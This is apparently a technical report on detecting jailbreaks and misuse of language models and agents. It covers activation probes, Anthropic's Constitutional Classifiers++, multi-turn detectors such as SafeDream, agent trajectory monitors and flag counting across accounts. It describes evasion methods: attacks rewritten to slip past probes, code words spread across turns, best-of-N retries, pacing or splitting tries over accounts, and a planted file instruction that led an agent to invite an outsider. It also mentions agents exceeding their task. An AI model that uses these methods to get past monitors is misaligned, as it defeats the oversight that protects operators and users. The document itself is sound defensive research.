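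Running a probe takes very little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, since a single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 8, the odd token would score 0.9997 on its own, but the average logit is −2.3, which gives a score of only 0.09. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the score is 0.88. As a result, the probe flags text only when the evidence is fairly consistent.

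In live use they replace the window with an exponential moving average, in which each new smoothed value is a mix of the latest logit and the previous smoothed value:

*s*(*t*) = α × *z*(*t*) + (1 − α) × *s*(*t* − 1)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old tokens lose influence. The software stores only one number between tokens, whereas a window would require it to keep the last 16.

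Training is also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to score it partway through. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph even though only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by e^(smoothed logit), divided by the sum of that quantity over the exchange. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then have little influence, so it can give the shared paragraph a low score without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which suits live use because a single flag ends the response.

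A probe that works well on short inputs can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on long ones, where the harmless examples averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares three of the probes with the two judges.

| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
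|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |

Averaging over a whole codebase dilutes a one-line request almost to nothing, so the linear probe missed nearly every long attack. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but that didn't solve the problem. Taking the highest score anywhere in the text causes false alarms, because a long text has more chances for a spike. One such probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Using the highest value of an exponential moving average (with α at 0.5, which gives the latest token half the weight) still flagged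 13.6% of them. The rolling-window probe, which uses the highest weighted average over any ten-token window, flagged only 1.2%. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The evidence is less clear on how well probes withstand deliberate evasion. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But the rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of the attacks that a model had rewritten to evade detection, twice as many as the Flash judge did. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. However, their probes read only inputs, and cyber-security is a hard domain, so the result may not hold for probes that also read the response.

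It is also unclear how much some probes add to the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared activation readers with those refusals at the same false-alarm rate. One published reader, Latent Guard, did worse than the refusals in 12 models when it read activations at one position in the prompt, and better in 12 models when it read them at another. Readers trained on carefully selected examples gave fewer false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, but more on jailbreak-style wrappers. A team that trains a probe should include the model's refusals as a baseline, since the model already produces them.

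Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. The invented company could train one if it hosted an open model, but if it used a closed model through an API, it would have to rely on the provider's probes or use detectors that work on text.

### Input, output or both together

An input check may have to judge an ambiguous request whose meaning becomes clear only in the response. An output check can miss failed attempts because they usually end in a harmless refusal, so someone who tries twenty versions of a jailbreak may go undetected until one works.

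The evidence is mixed on whether input or output checks cause fewer false alarms. In *SelfGrader*, Llama Guard wrongly flagged more prompts when it checked only the input than when it also checked the response. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* found the same 98% accuracy on harmless prompts whether Llama Guard ran before or after the answer. *GuardrailAgent* suggests that operators can better decide whether they need both checks by measuring how many of the attacks missed by the input check are caught by the output check. Even if both checks have high detection rates, combining them adds little if they miss the same attacks.

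For agents, it can help to withhold some text from the judge. One of the judges in Google's tests reads only the user's request and the model's proposed response, and checks whether the response makes sense for that request. It never reads the retrieved text, where an attacker might plant instructions. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence on Gemini 2.0, at most 3% succeeded against this judge, compared with 62% to 75% against the perplexity filter. Those figures come from a single scenario in which the attacker tried to extract a passport number through a calendar tool. The judge also depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which it isn't in a jailbreak attempt.

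Checking the input before the model starts to answer delays the response for every user. According to Google's report, a classifier outside the model can instead run while the model generates its answer, which hides most of the delay but wastes some computing when the request is blocked. Waiting for the complete output allows a better-informed decision, but users then can't read the answer as it is generated.

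A streaming classifier scores the answer in small batches and stops it if the score gets too high. This adds little delay for ordinary users, but an attacker keeps whatever text arrived before the stop. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if their classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

An agent's tool calls need stricter handling than its text, because stopping the model can't undo a command that has already run, such as one that deleted a table. The surrounding software can let the employee read an explanation as the model writes it, but it should hold a database command until the command is complete and a detector has scored it.

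### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has given the most detailed public account of a live jailbreak filter. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. They cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to compute use and 0.38% to refusals of harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues described the successor in January 2026 and later presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It is meant to stop universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

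The earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, and the response classifier never received the prompt. Further testing showed that attackers could distribute or disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the response looked harmful by itself. For example, a response in code words can look innocent without the prompt that defined them. These disguises also made the model less capable, but by varying amounts. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The researchers worry that attackers could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

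The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, then the response in batches as the model generates it, with the whole conversation as context. They fine-tuned it from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and found that a standard input classifier could do the job without special training. The filter used 50% more compute than the one it replaced because a Haiku-sized model also had to read the outputs.

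A cascade reduced the compute required. As in Claude Code's two-stage classifier, a lightweight detector screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive one. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the first version, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, with 33% going to the first stage and 10% to the second. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but an updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

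A linear probe then replaced the lightweight classifier. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, all concerning these weapons, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed roughly 1.4% of attacks. It caught almost as many as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two detectors tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their logits worked better than using either alone.

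In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe follows every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25. The classifier's logit, which indicates a harmless exchange, slightly outweighs the probe's, which indicates a harmful one. Whether the system refuses depends on the threshold.

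In Google DeepMind's cascade, by contrast, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, so that the probe clears low-scoring prompts and flags high-scoring ones by itself, and a language model judges only those in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars were wide and overlapped for most settings. Letting the probe flag prompts by itself saves money, but Anthropic's design gives every user the probe flags a second check before a refusal. OpenAI has used a third design, in which the first stage only determines whether the content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology.

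Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each of its systems, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers had to find one technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against a list of key information, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as one from an undefended model. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of its answers passed.

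The compute column in the results table compares each filter's compute use with that of the previous generation, not with the compute used to run the model itself.

| System | Compute overhead (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
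| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the production system needs only about a fortieth as much compute as the baseline exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

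The security result is strong but less precise. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the production system got answers to all eight questions at an undefended model's level of detail, or even at half that level. But one row has only one vulnerability and another has five, so chance could explain the difference. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the questions between campaigns. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

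The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused, so it could include some real jailbreak attempts and isn't strictly a false-positive rate. It is also slightly higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade, so the savings may have come with a small increase in refusals.

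### From eight questions to an agent's actions

The red-teamers attacked a model through an API to get text out of it, and the paper doesn't describe any agent tools. The graders measured how much useful detail an answer contained, which is sensible for weapons information. But a harmful database command can be one line long and contain no information the attacker didn't already have. The results therefore don't show how often the system would stop a jailbroken agent from exporting customer records. The classifier's written rules concern weapons, so they give it no basis for flagging such an export.

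The low refusal rate may not carry over either. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with chemical or nuclear weapons, so they are relatively easy to clear. Kramár and colleagues chose to study cyber-attacks because harmful requests closely resemble valuable defensive work, and even their rolling-window probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions. An operations agent with a shell and a database client is much closer to the cyber-attack case. To estimate how often such a filter would interrupt its staff, the operator would need examples of their harmless requests, especially those from administrators and security testers.

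Cunningham and colleagues also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and classifiers, but an agent can exceed that by opening a few large log files. The Gemini results show how badly a detector can fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Much of an agent's text comes from tools instead of the user, and the red-teaming didn't test whether the classifier could distinguish a user's jailbreak attempt from an instruction planted in a ticket.

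Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifier could work as jailbreaks, however good it was. An agent has more of this software, including the code that runs tools, returns their results and retries failed calls. The agent's operator should test that a flagged call doesn't run, including when the classifier times out or the agent sends the call again.

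## Following a whole conversation and its tool calls

A filter that scores each exchange separately ignores what happened in earlier turns. Suppose an employee of the invented company wants a copy of the customer table, which the agent must not export. She asks which tables hold email addresses, then asks for a query that lists all the addresses, and then asks for the result as a file in a shared folder. The filter scores these requests 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of them. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the last request, but it would also flag every colleague who asks to save a query result.

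*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, who exploited the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-prompt attacks don't. *SpecGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor dialogues, notes that no single message in such attacks contains the harmful intent. A detector therefore needs some memory of earlier turns. It can reread the whole history at every turn, keep a summary, or add up the evidence from each turn.

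### Rereading the history

The most direct method is to score the whole conversation so far each time a new message arrives. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) measured how much this helps by replaying the same conversations twice, once with only the current user turn as input and once with all user turns so far.

Their detector starts with a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that each text becomes a point in space. They trained it to place harmful texts near each other and away from harmless ones, then grouped the points of each class into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. For a new text, the detector measures the distance *d*(h) to the nearest harmful prototype and *d*(b) to the nearest harmless one, and computes

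score = e^(−*d*(h)/*T*) / (e^(−*d*(h)/*T*) + e^(−*d*(b)/*T*))

The constant *T* controls how sharply the score changes with distance. A text equally far from both kinds of prototype scores 0.5.

The replay used 896 conversations in which the attacks replace words with code words and spread their instructions over several turns. Of the 328 harmless conversations, 160 contain harmful or toxic vocabulary but have a harmless goal. Qiu and Li counted a conversation as flagged if any of its turns was above the threshold. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

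| Text scored at each turn | Harmful conversations missed | Plainly harmless ones flagged | Harmless ones with harmful vocabulary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current turn only | 36 of 568 | 48 of 168 | 120 of 160 |
| All user turns so far | 24 of 568 | 0 of 168 | 72 of 160 |

The conversation history helped most with false alarms. The false-positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, while the share of missed attacks fell only from 6.3% to 4.2%. This may be because part of a harmless conversation can look alarming without the earlier turns. All the remaining false alarms came from harmless conversations that contained harmful vocabulary, and the detector still flagged nearly half of those conversations.

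How much history helps depends on the version of the detector. Qiu and Li saved six versions during training. The earliest flagged every conversation, with or without history. In the other five, history reduced false alarms, but it reduced missed attacks in only three and increased them in two. These errors arose partly because Qiu and Li had chosen the thresholds on complete prompts, then applied them to unfinished conversations. An ordinary classifier built on the same encoder did worse with thresholds chosen this way, flagging every conversation in most versions.

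Flagging on any turn also gives the detector several chances to raise a false alarm. When it classified single-prompt versions of the same conversations once each, its false-positive rate was 11.0%, half the rate in the replay. The rule also counts a flag on the last turn the same as one on the second, so the study shows whether history improves detection but not whether it makes detection earlier.

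Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation in long sessions. If every turn adds 500 tokens, a 40-turn conversation contains 20,000 tokens, but a detector that starts from the beginning each time will have read 410,000. Storing the detector's intermediate computations avoids much of this work. It doesn't prevent a long history from diluting the few turns that matter, which is why the Gemini probes missed long attacks.

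### Summarising it

A detector can instead reduce each turn to a short representation and analyze those representations together. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Zscaler, a security company. One part of the model encodes each turn separately. A smaller part then looks for patterns across the encoded turns and can go back to the details of a particular turn when necessary.

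The system reached an F1 of 0.94 on 14,038 conversations. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative Hu and colleagues tried, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-positive rate. F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test set, so it doesn't predict precision in live traffic. The more transferable finding is that a version whose conversation module used only one of the two attention mechanisms had a false-positive rate 2.26 percentage points higher.

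An operator without the means to train such a model could ask a language model for a running prose summary, which has the advantage that a reviewer can read it. But the summary may leave out the exact path or address that later makes a tool call suspicious, so the software should keep pointers to the original turns. The software should also treat the summary as untrusted, because the original text may contain instructions aimed at the summariser.

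### Adding up the evidence

The cheapest memory is a single number. For each turn, the detector estimates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such a turn in an attack divided by its probability in ordinary use. Suppose every turn in a conversation is 3 times likelier in an attack and the detector raises an alarm at a ratio of 20. No turn comes close by itself. But if the turns are independent, the ratios multiply, and three turns together reach

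3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Detectors usually add logarithms instead, which gives the same answer. Each turn contributes log 3, or about 1.10, and the alarm level is log 20, or about 3.00. The total is 2.20 after two turns and 3.30 after three. A turn that is more likely in ordinary use than in an attack has a negative logarithm and lowers the total.

The multiplication is valid only if, within attacks and within ordinary use, one turn provides no information about the next. Real conversations aren't like that because people stay on a subject. Suppose 30% of attacks and 10% of ordinary conversations open with a question about customer emails, a ratio of 3. After that opening, a second question about customer emails follows in 90% of attacks but also in 60% of ordinary conversations. Its ratio, given the first question, is only 1.5. If a third follows in 96% of attacks and 80% of ordinary conversations,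 its ratio is 1.2. The correct total is

3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4

which is far below the alarm level. The detector that reached 27 had counted much the same evidence three times. An administrator who spends an hour on one sensitive table would set it off.

A designer can deal with this by estimating each ratio conditionally on the earlier turns, as in the second calculation, but that takes a lot of data. A simpler method is to stop treating the total as a true ratio and set the alarm level using totals from the operator's own ordinary conversations, so that only an acceptable share of them reach it. The operator should check long conversations separately because they have more turns in which to accumulate a high total.

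### SafeDream

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a detector around a running total and measured how early it raises the alarm. The detector reads 3,584 activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after the model has processed the whole conversation so far and before it answers the user's latest message. The detector compresses the activations into 69 numbers, five of which measure directions associated with refusing requests. A small network converts these into a risk score between 0 and 1.

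The detector accumulates these scores with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. Let Λ(*t*) be the log-odds of the risk score at turn *t*, that is, log(score / (1 − score)), and let κ be the average log-odds in ordinary conversations. The running total is

*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t* − 1) + Λ(*t*) − κ), with *G*(0) = 0

If κ is −3, which corresponds to a score of about 0.05, the detector would treat the employee whose requests scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as follows. The log-odds of her requests are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.85. Subtracting κ from each gives 0.80, 1.61 and 2.15, so her total rises to 0.8, then 2.4, then 4.6. With an alarm level of 4, the detector flags the third request. If a different employee makes one request that scores 0.3 and then makes requests that score 0.02, his total rises to 2.15 and falls back to zero within three turns. Because the total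 can't go below zero, a long stretch of harmless questions can't offset suspicious requests made later.

The detector runs a simulation only when the total is high but still below the alarm level. A second small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change over the next three turns. The detector runs this network eight times with user messages drawn at random from known attacks and eight times with messages from ordinary conversations. If the attack messages push the total much higher than the ordinary ones do, the detector raises the alarm early. The simulation adds less than a tenth of a second.

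Yan and colleagues define the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers judge the model's response harmful. The lead is the number of turns between the alarm and that point.

| Test set | Attacks flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 |
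| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 |

The eight other methods in the comparison all had shorter leads. On XGuard-Train, where conversations average about five turns, the best of the eight was TARS, which trains the model itself to resist attacks. Its lead was 0.38 turns, though it also flagged fewer ordinary conversations, at 5.9%. WildGuard, a guard model that judged each response separately, flagged attacks 0.53 turns too late on average and also flagged 22.4% of ordinary conversations.

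A lead of zero turns can be enough for a chatbot, because the filter can still withhold the harmful answer. An extra turn of warning is more valuable for an agent, which may run several tool calls in response to one message. The extra turn also gives the operator time for a slower check.

Without CUSUM, its running total of evidence, SafeDream caught 93.8% of the attacks on XGuard-Train with a lead of 1.49 turns, but flagged 13.8% of ordinary conversations. Adding CUSUM shortened the lead by about a third of a turn and lowered the detection rate by five percentage points, but removed over two-fifths of the false alarms. Removing the simulation instead reduced the lead to 0.53 turns. When the detector simulated only attacks, with no ordinary future for comparison, it flagged 25.6% of ordinary conversations.

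How early SafeDream's alarm comes depends heavily on when harm is taken to begin. If one classifier out of three is enough to mark the compliance point, the average lead on XGuard-Train falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, meaning that at least one classifier had typically found a response harmful a turn or two before the alarm. SafeDream still did better under that definition than the four methods Yan and colleagues compared it with, but its alarm would not be early for an operator worried about partial answers.

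The experiments are also relevant to the independence problem. Yan and colleagues trained several networks to separate attacks from ordinary conversations on the same topics, and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary conversation. The network that SafeDream uses scored 0.908. Shuffling the order of the turns reduced this to 0.633, which means that much of its performance depends on the order of the turns. A network that processed each turn separately scored 0.517, where chance is 0.5. That last figure deserves some caution because, in another experiment, a version that Yan and colleagues describe as reduced to single-turn classification still caught 83.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 9.8%.

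Yan and colleagues justify CUSUM with a proof that it gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The classic proof assumes independent observations, but SafeDream's risk scores are not independent, because the detector computes each one from the whole conversation so far and one alarming message can raise several scores in a row. The measured error rates are still valid, but the proof doesn't guarantee them in other traffic.

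Those rates may change in live use. GPT-4o wrote the ordinary conversations, and Yan and colleagues replaced any in which one of their three classifiers flagged a turn. This removed some of the conversations most likely to cause false alarms. But every remaining ordinary conversation shared its topic with an attack, which makes the test conversations harder to classify than most office traffic. If the XGuard-Train rates held at the invented company, it would get about 1,580 false flags and nine correct ones a day. All the experiments used one small model. The detector, like any probe, needs access to the model's activations.

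### From messages to tool calls

An agent can do harm through a series of permitted calls, just as a user can reach a forbidden answer through a series of acceptable questions. *HARDE* (2026), a study of controls on agents at run time, describes a case in which a user asked an agent to upload new files to a code repository. One file contained a planted instruction, and the agent proposed inviting an outsider to collaborate on the repository. A rule about single actions would have allowed this, because inviting a collaborator is normal. A monitor that checked the whole trajectory traced the invitation to the file instead of the user, blocked it and directed the agent back to the upload, which it completed.

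Some detectors look for a known order of events. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes ChainWatch, which compares a series of tool calls with six stages of an attack. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers hidden stages from observed events. Other detectors use a language model to read the trajectory. *SpecGuard* proposes that the designer instead define a violation as an explicit rule about the order of events, which software can check. The invented company could write a rule requiring a recorded approval for any upload that follows a refused export in the same session. Such a rule is easy to audit but covers only sequences that someone anticipated.

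Timing matters more when monitoring tool calls than when monitoring a conversation. The detector in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) needs every call in a session before it can produce a score, so it suits audits and investigations but not blocking. The monitor in *HARDE* judges a proposed call before it runs. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* mentions an early-intervention rate, which accounts for both whether and when a monitor detects harm. For an operations agent, the natural deadline for detection is the first call that nobody can undo.

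According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), trajectory detectors are most valuable when an operator lacks the resources to inspect the content of everything its agents send, because they can select the risky sessions for closer inspection. An operator that already inspects all outgoing content gets earlier warnings and a better order for its review queue, but no additional detections. This conclusion applies to data leaving the company, not to other harms such as a deleted table.

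### A trajectory detector step by step

Snowflake has published the fullest account of how such a detector prepares and judges a session. To illustrate its steps, suppose a session at the invented company contains 260 events. At event 14, the agent refuses to export the customer table. At event 171, after many ordinary tickets, it queries the whole table because the user wants it checked for duplicates. At event 248, it uploads a compressed file to an outside address.

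The database client, ticketing system and shell all keep logs in different formats. The detector normalises them into one ordered sequence in which every event has an identifier, a time and a source (the user, the agent or a tool). Each event also has to include its content. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* found that call metadata was insufficient to detect attacks. A log that records only that the agent opened a ticket can't show whether the ticket contained an instruction or whether the agent followed it.

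A session should be redacted before it goes to the detector's models, because it may contain passwords, access keys and customers' names that the models don't need. Snowflake replaces identities with aliases that apply only within one session, and keeps the real identities separately for routing and review. A scan then checks for remaining sensitive data. If it finds any, the whole session fails and none of it goes to the model. Redaction has to preserve the differences that matter for safety. If it replaced every server address with the same word, the upload at event 248 would look like a transfer between two internal machines.

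A session may be too long to fit into the screening model, or long enough that the model overlooks things. Snowflake splits sessions only between events and lets neighbouring pieces overlap. With pieces of 100 events and an overlap of 20, the example becomes events 1–100, 81–180 and 161–260. The overlap protects sequences that cross a boundary, but it doesn't connect the refusal at event 14, in the first piece, with the query and upload in the third. Snowflake combines the pieces into one result for the session and preserves the surrounding context. In the example, the detector should attach the operator's rules, the user's requests and any earlier refusals to every piece, because otherwise the third piece will look like a routine backup.

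In the screening step, a model that is cheap to run reads each piece and passes on only the suspicious ones, as in the cascades described earlier. It returns a decision, the supporting evidence, a short reason and a confidence score in a fixed format. Snowflake treats a model error or a malformed answer as a failure that the software must retry or report, never as a harmless result. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the screening model by making it produce malformed output.

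A more capable model reassesses the suspicious sessions using facts that the trajectory doesn't contain, such as the user's role and the scope of any authorised work. A suspicious upload, for example, may be part of an approved migration to a new supplier. It is much more suspicious if the user is an accountant with no approval on file and the agent had already refused an export. The model can receive the role and scope without the person's name.

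The finding lists the identifiers of the events behind it, here 14, 171 and 248, so a reviewer can open those entries in the original log and catch cases where the model misread the session or invented an event. Snowflake tells its reviewers to treat a finding as the start of an investigation, not as a conclusion about someone's intent.

### What Snowflake measured

Snowflake's results come from the vendor's own tests, described in two differently worded posts. The post that appears to be older includes a review of 610 flagged sessions. The other omits that review and reports the later trials and production figures mentioned above.

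| Test | What the detector examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of flags | 610 sessions it had already flagged | 21 confirmed, 2 candidates, 26 in need of more context, 561 authorised work |
| Security testers | About 6,000 sessions over three weeks | Risky activity for every user, but no alerts after considering authorised scope |
| Ordinary engineers | About 12,000 trajectories | 3 people flagged, 1 of them correctly |
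| Production | About 18,000 trajectories a day | Under 0.2% flagged |

Each test measured something different, so the figures don't contradict each other. Only the 610-session review gives a usable estimate of precision, which was 3.4% if only the 21 confirmed cases were real and 8.0% if all 28 undecided cases were real too. Precision for jailbreak attempts was probably lower, since the confirmed cases included agents that had exceeded their task. Snowflake warns against reading the review as production accuracy, partly because the detector had selected the sessions. For the same reason, the review can't show how many attempts the detector missed.

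Reviewers found that most of the 561 authorised sessions contained permission checks, troubleshooting, defensive security reviews and similar work that mechanically resembled an attack. The model's confidence poorly predicted which flags were right, so raising the threshold would not have helped much. Snowflake concluded that the evidence had to include ownership, authorisation and the scope of the request before a case reached a person.

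The trial with security testers suggests that this works, at least for suppressing false alarms. It also provides the closest thing to a measured detection rate, since the detector detected every participant before accounting for their authorisation. But Snowflake counted users rather than sessions, so a tester with dozens of sessions needed to look risky in only one to count as detected. The trial also doesn't show that the system would detect a tester who went beyond the authorised scope, or a thief using a tester's account.

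In the later trials, Snowflake checked for missed cases by having three reasoning models independently review every trace, including those the detector had cleared. People then examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible design, although an attempt that all three models missed would never have reached a person. Snowflake doesn't say how many missed cases the review found.

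The 3.4% precision from the earlier review can't be assumed to apply to the production figure, because the detector had changed. If it did apply, the fewer than 36 daily flags would contain about one real case. According to the earlier post, the detector focused on misuse by users and wasn't designed to detect misbehaving agents in general, whereas the later post covers both. The earlier post also gives an accuracy of 98.2% for fast screening models without describing the test, but at the invented company, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

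An operator considering such a detector could get a better estimate by testing it on sessions from its own security testers. The operator could take a random sample of these sessions, remove the record of the testers' authorisation, and count how many produce an alert. It could then restore the record and run the same sessions again to see how many alerts the context removes. Some sessions should deliberately go outside the authorised scope, because the detector should flag those both times.

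## Connecting attempts across sessions and accounts

A user whose attempt fails can open a new session and try again, and a detector that examines one session at a time then has to start from nothing. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts and each try is independent of the others. The filter blocks all of a user's 100 tries with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one gets through is

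1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The model may still refuse an attempt that the filter misses, but no operator would want to rely on that given these odds.

On average, the same filter also blocks 99 of the 100 tries, and counting those blocks can lower the user's chance of success without improving the filter. If a counter stops the account at its tenth flag, the user succeeds only if one of the first ten tries gets through. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Stopping at the fifth flag reduces it to 4.9%.

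The user can cancel this gain by spreading the tries over 20 accounts, five on each. No account then reaches ten flags, and the chance of at least one miss is 63% again. An operator or provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong to the same user and count flags across them.

### When tries are not independent

Real attempts resemble each other, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. Users also learn from refusals. The table shows how much this matters for 100 attempts.

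| How the tries are related | Chance that at least one gets through | Average number blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each missed 1% of the time | 63% | 99 |
| Ten groups of ten copies, where each group passes or fails together | 9.6% | 99 |
| 100 copies that all pass or fail together | 1% | 99 |
| Independent, but the miss rate rises from 1% to 3% after 50 tries | 87% | 98 |

The average barely changes, but it can mislead. If the filter treats 100 copies identically, it blocks all of them 99% of the time and none 1% of the time. The counter therefore stays at zero exactly when the user gets through.

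Most real attacks probably fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. This can work only if small changes sometimes alter the outcome.

When a run of flags ends suddenly, the user may have given up, or they may have found a jailbreak that works and kept using it. A user who gave up will usually drop the subject, while one who succeeded may go on to a long session about it that raises no flags. A reviewer should therefore read what came after the last flag as well as the flagged messages.

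### What links separate attempts

The simplest way to connect attempts is to count each account's flags over a rolling window, such as the past 24 hours or 30 days. If an employee has 50 exchanges a day with the operations agent and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the employee will collect about 1.5 false flags in 30 days, so ten would be unusual. But false flags cluster on certain people. Google DeepMind's best probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions. If the filter wrongly flagged a security tester's exchanges at that rate, a tester with the same workload would reach ten flags in about three days. The counter therefore needs to adjust for the person's job.

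A patient user can also stay under the limit by trying once every four days, which never produces more than eight flags in a 30-day window. At that pace, 100 tries on one account would take more than a year, so the counter still slows the attack down. With 20 accounts, they would take less than three weeks.

A model provider may see a whole company as one account. If the invented company sends all its traffic through a single API key, the provider cannot tell one employee who made ten attempts from ten employees who each caused a false flag. The operator can fix this by labeling each request with a stable pseudonym for the user, if the API accepts one.

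**Near-duplicate prompts** can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. A standard method converts the text to a uniform format, breaks it into overlapping three-word sequences, and divides the number of sequences two messages share by the number that appear in either. A 12-word message without repeated phrases has ten sequences. Replacing one word in the middle changes three, so the two versions share seven out of 13, a similarity of 0.54. In a 102-word message, the same change leaves 97 shared sequences out of 103, or 0.94. One similarity threshold won't suit both short and long messages. To catch thoroughly reworded prompts, the software can compare meaning instead, as some of the runtime filters do.

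Ordinary work also produces duplicates, because colleagues paste the same error message or start from the same template. It therefore makes sense to search mainly for copies of messages that a detector has already flagged. Even then, a match shows only that two people used the same text. Ines and Paul, for example, sent identical requests for a port scan, but only one of them had permission.

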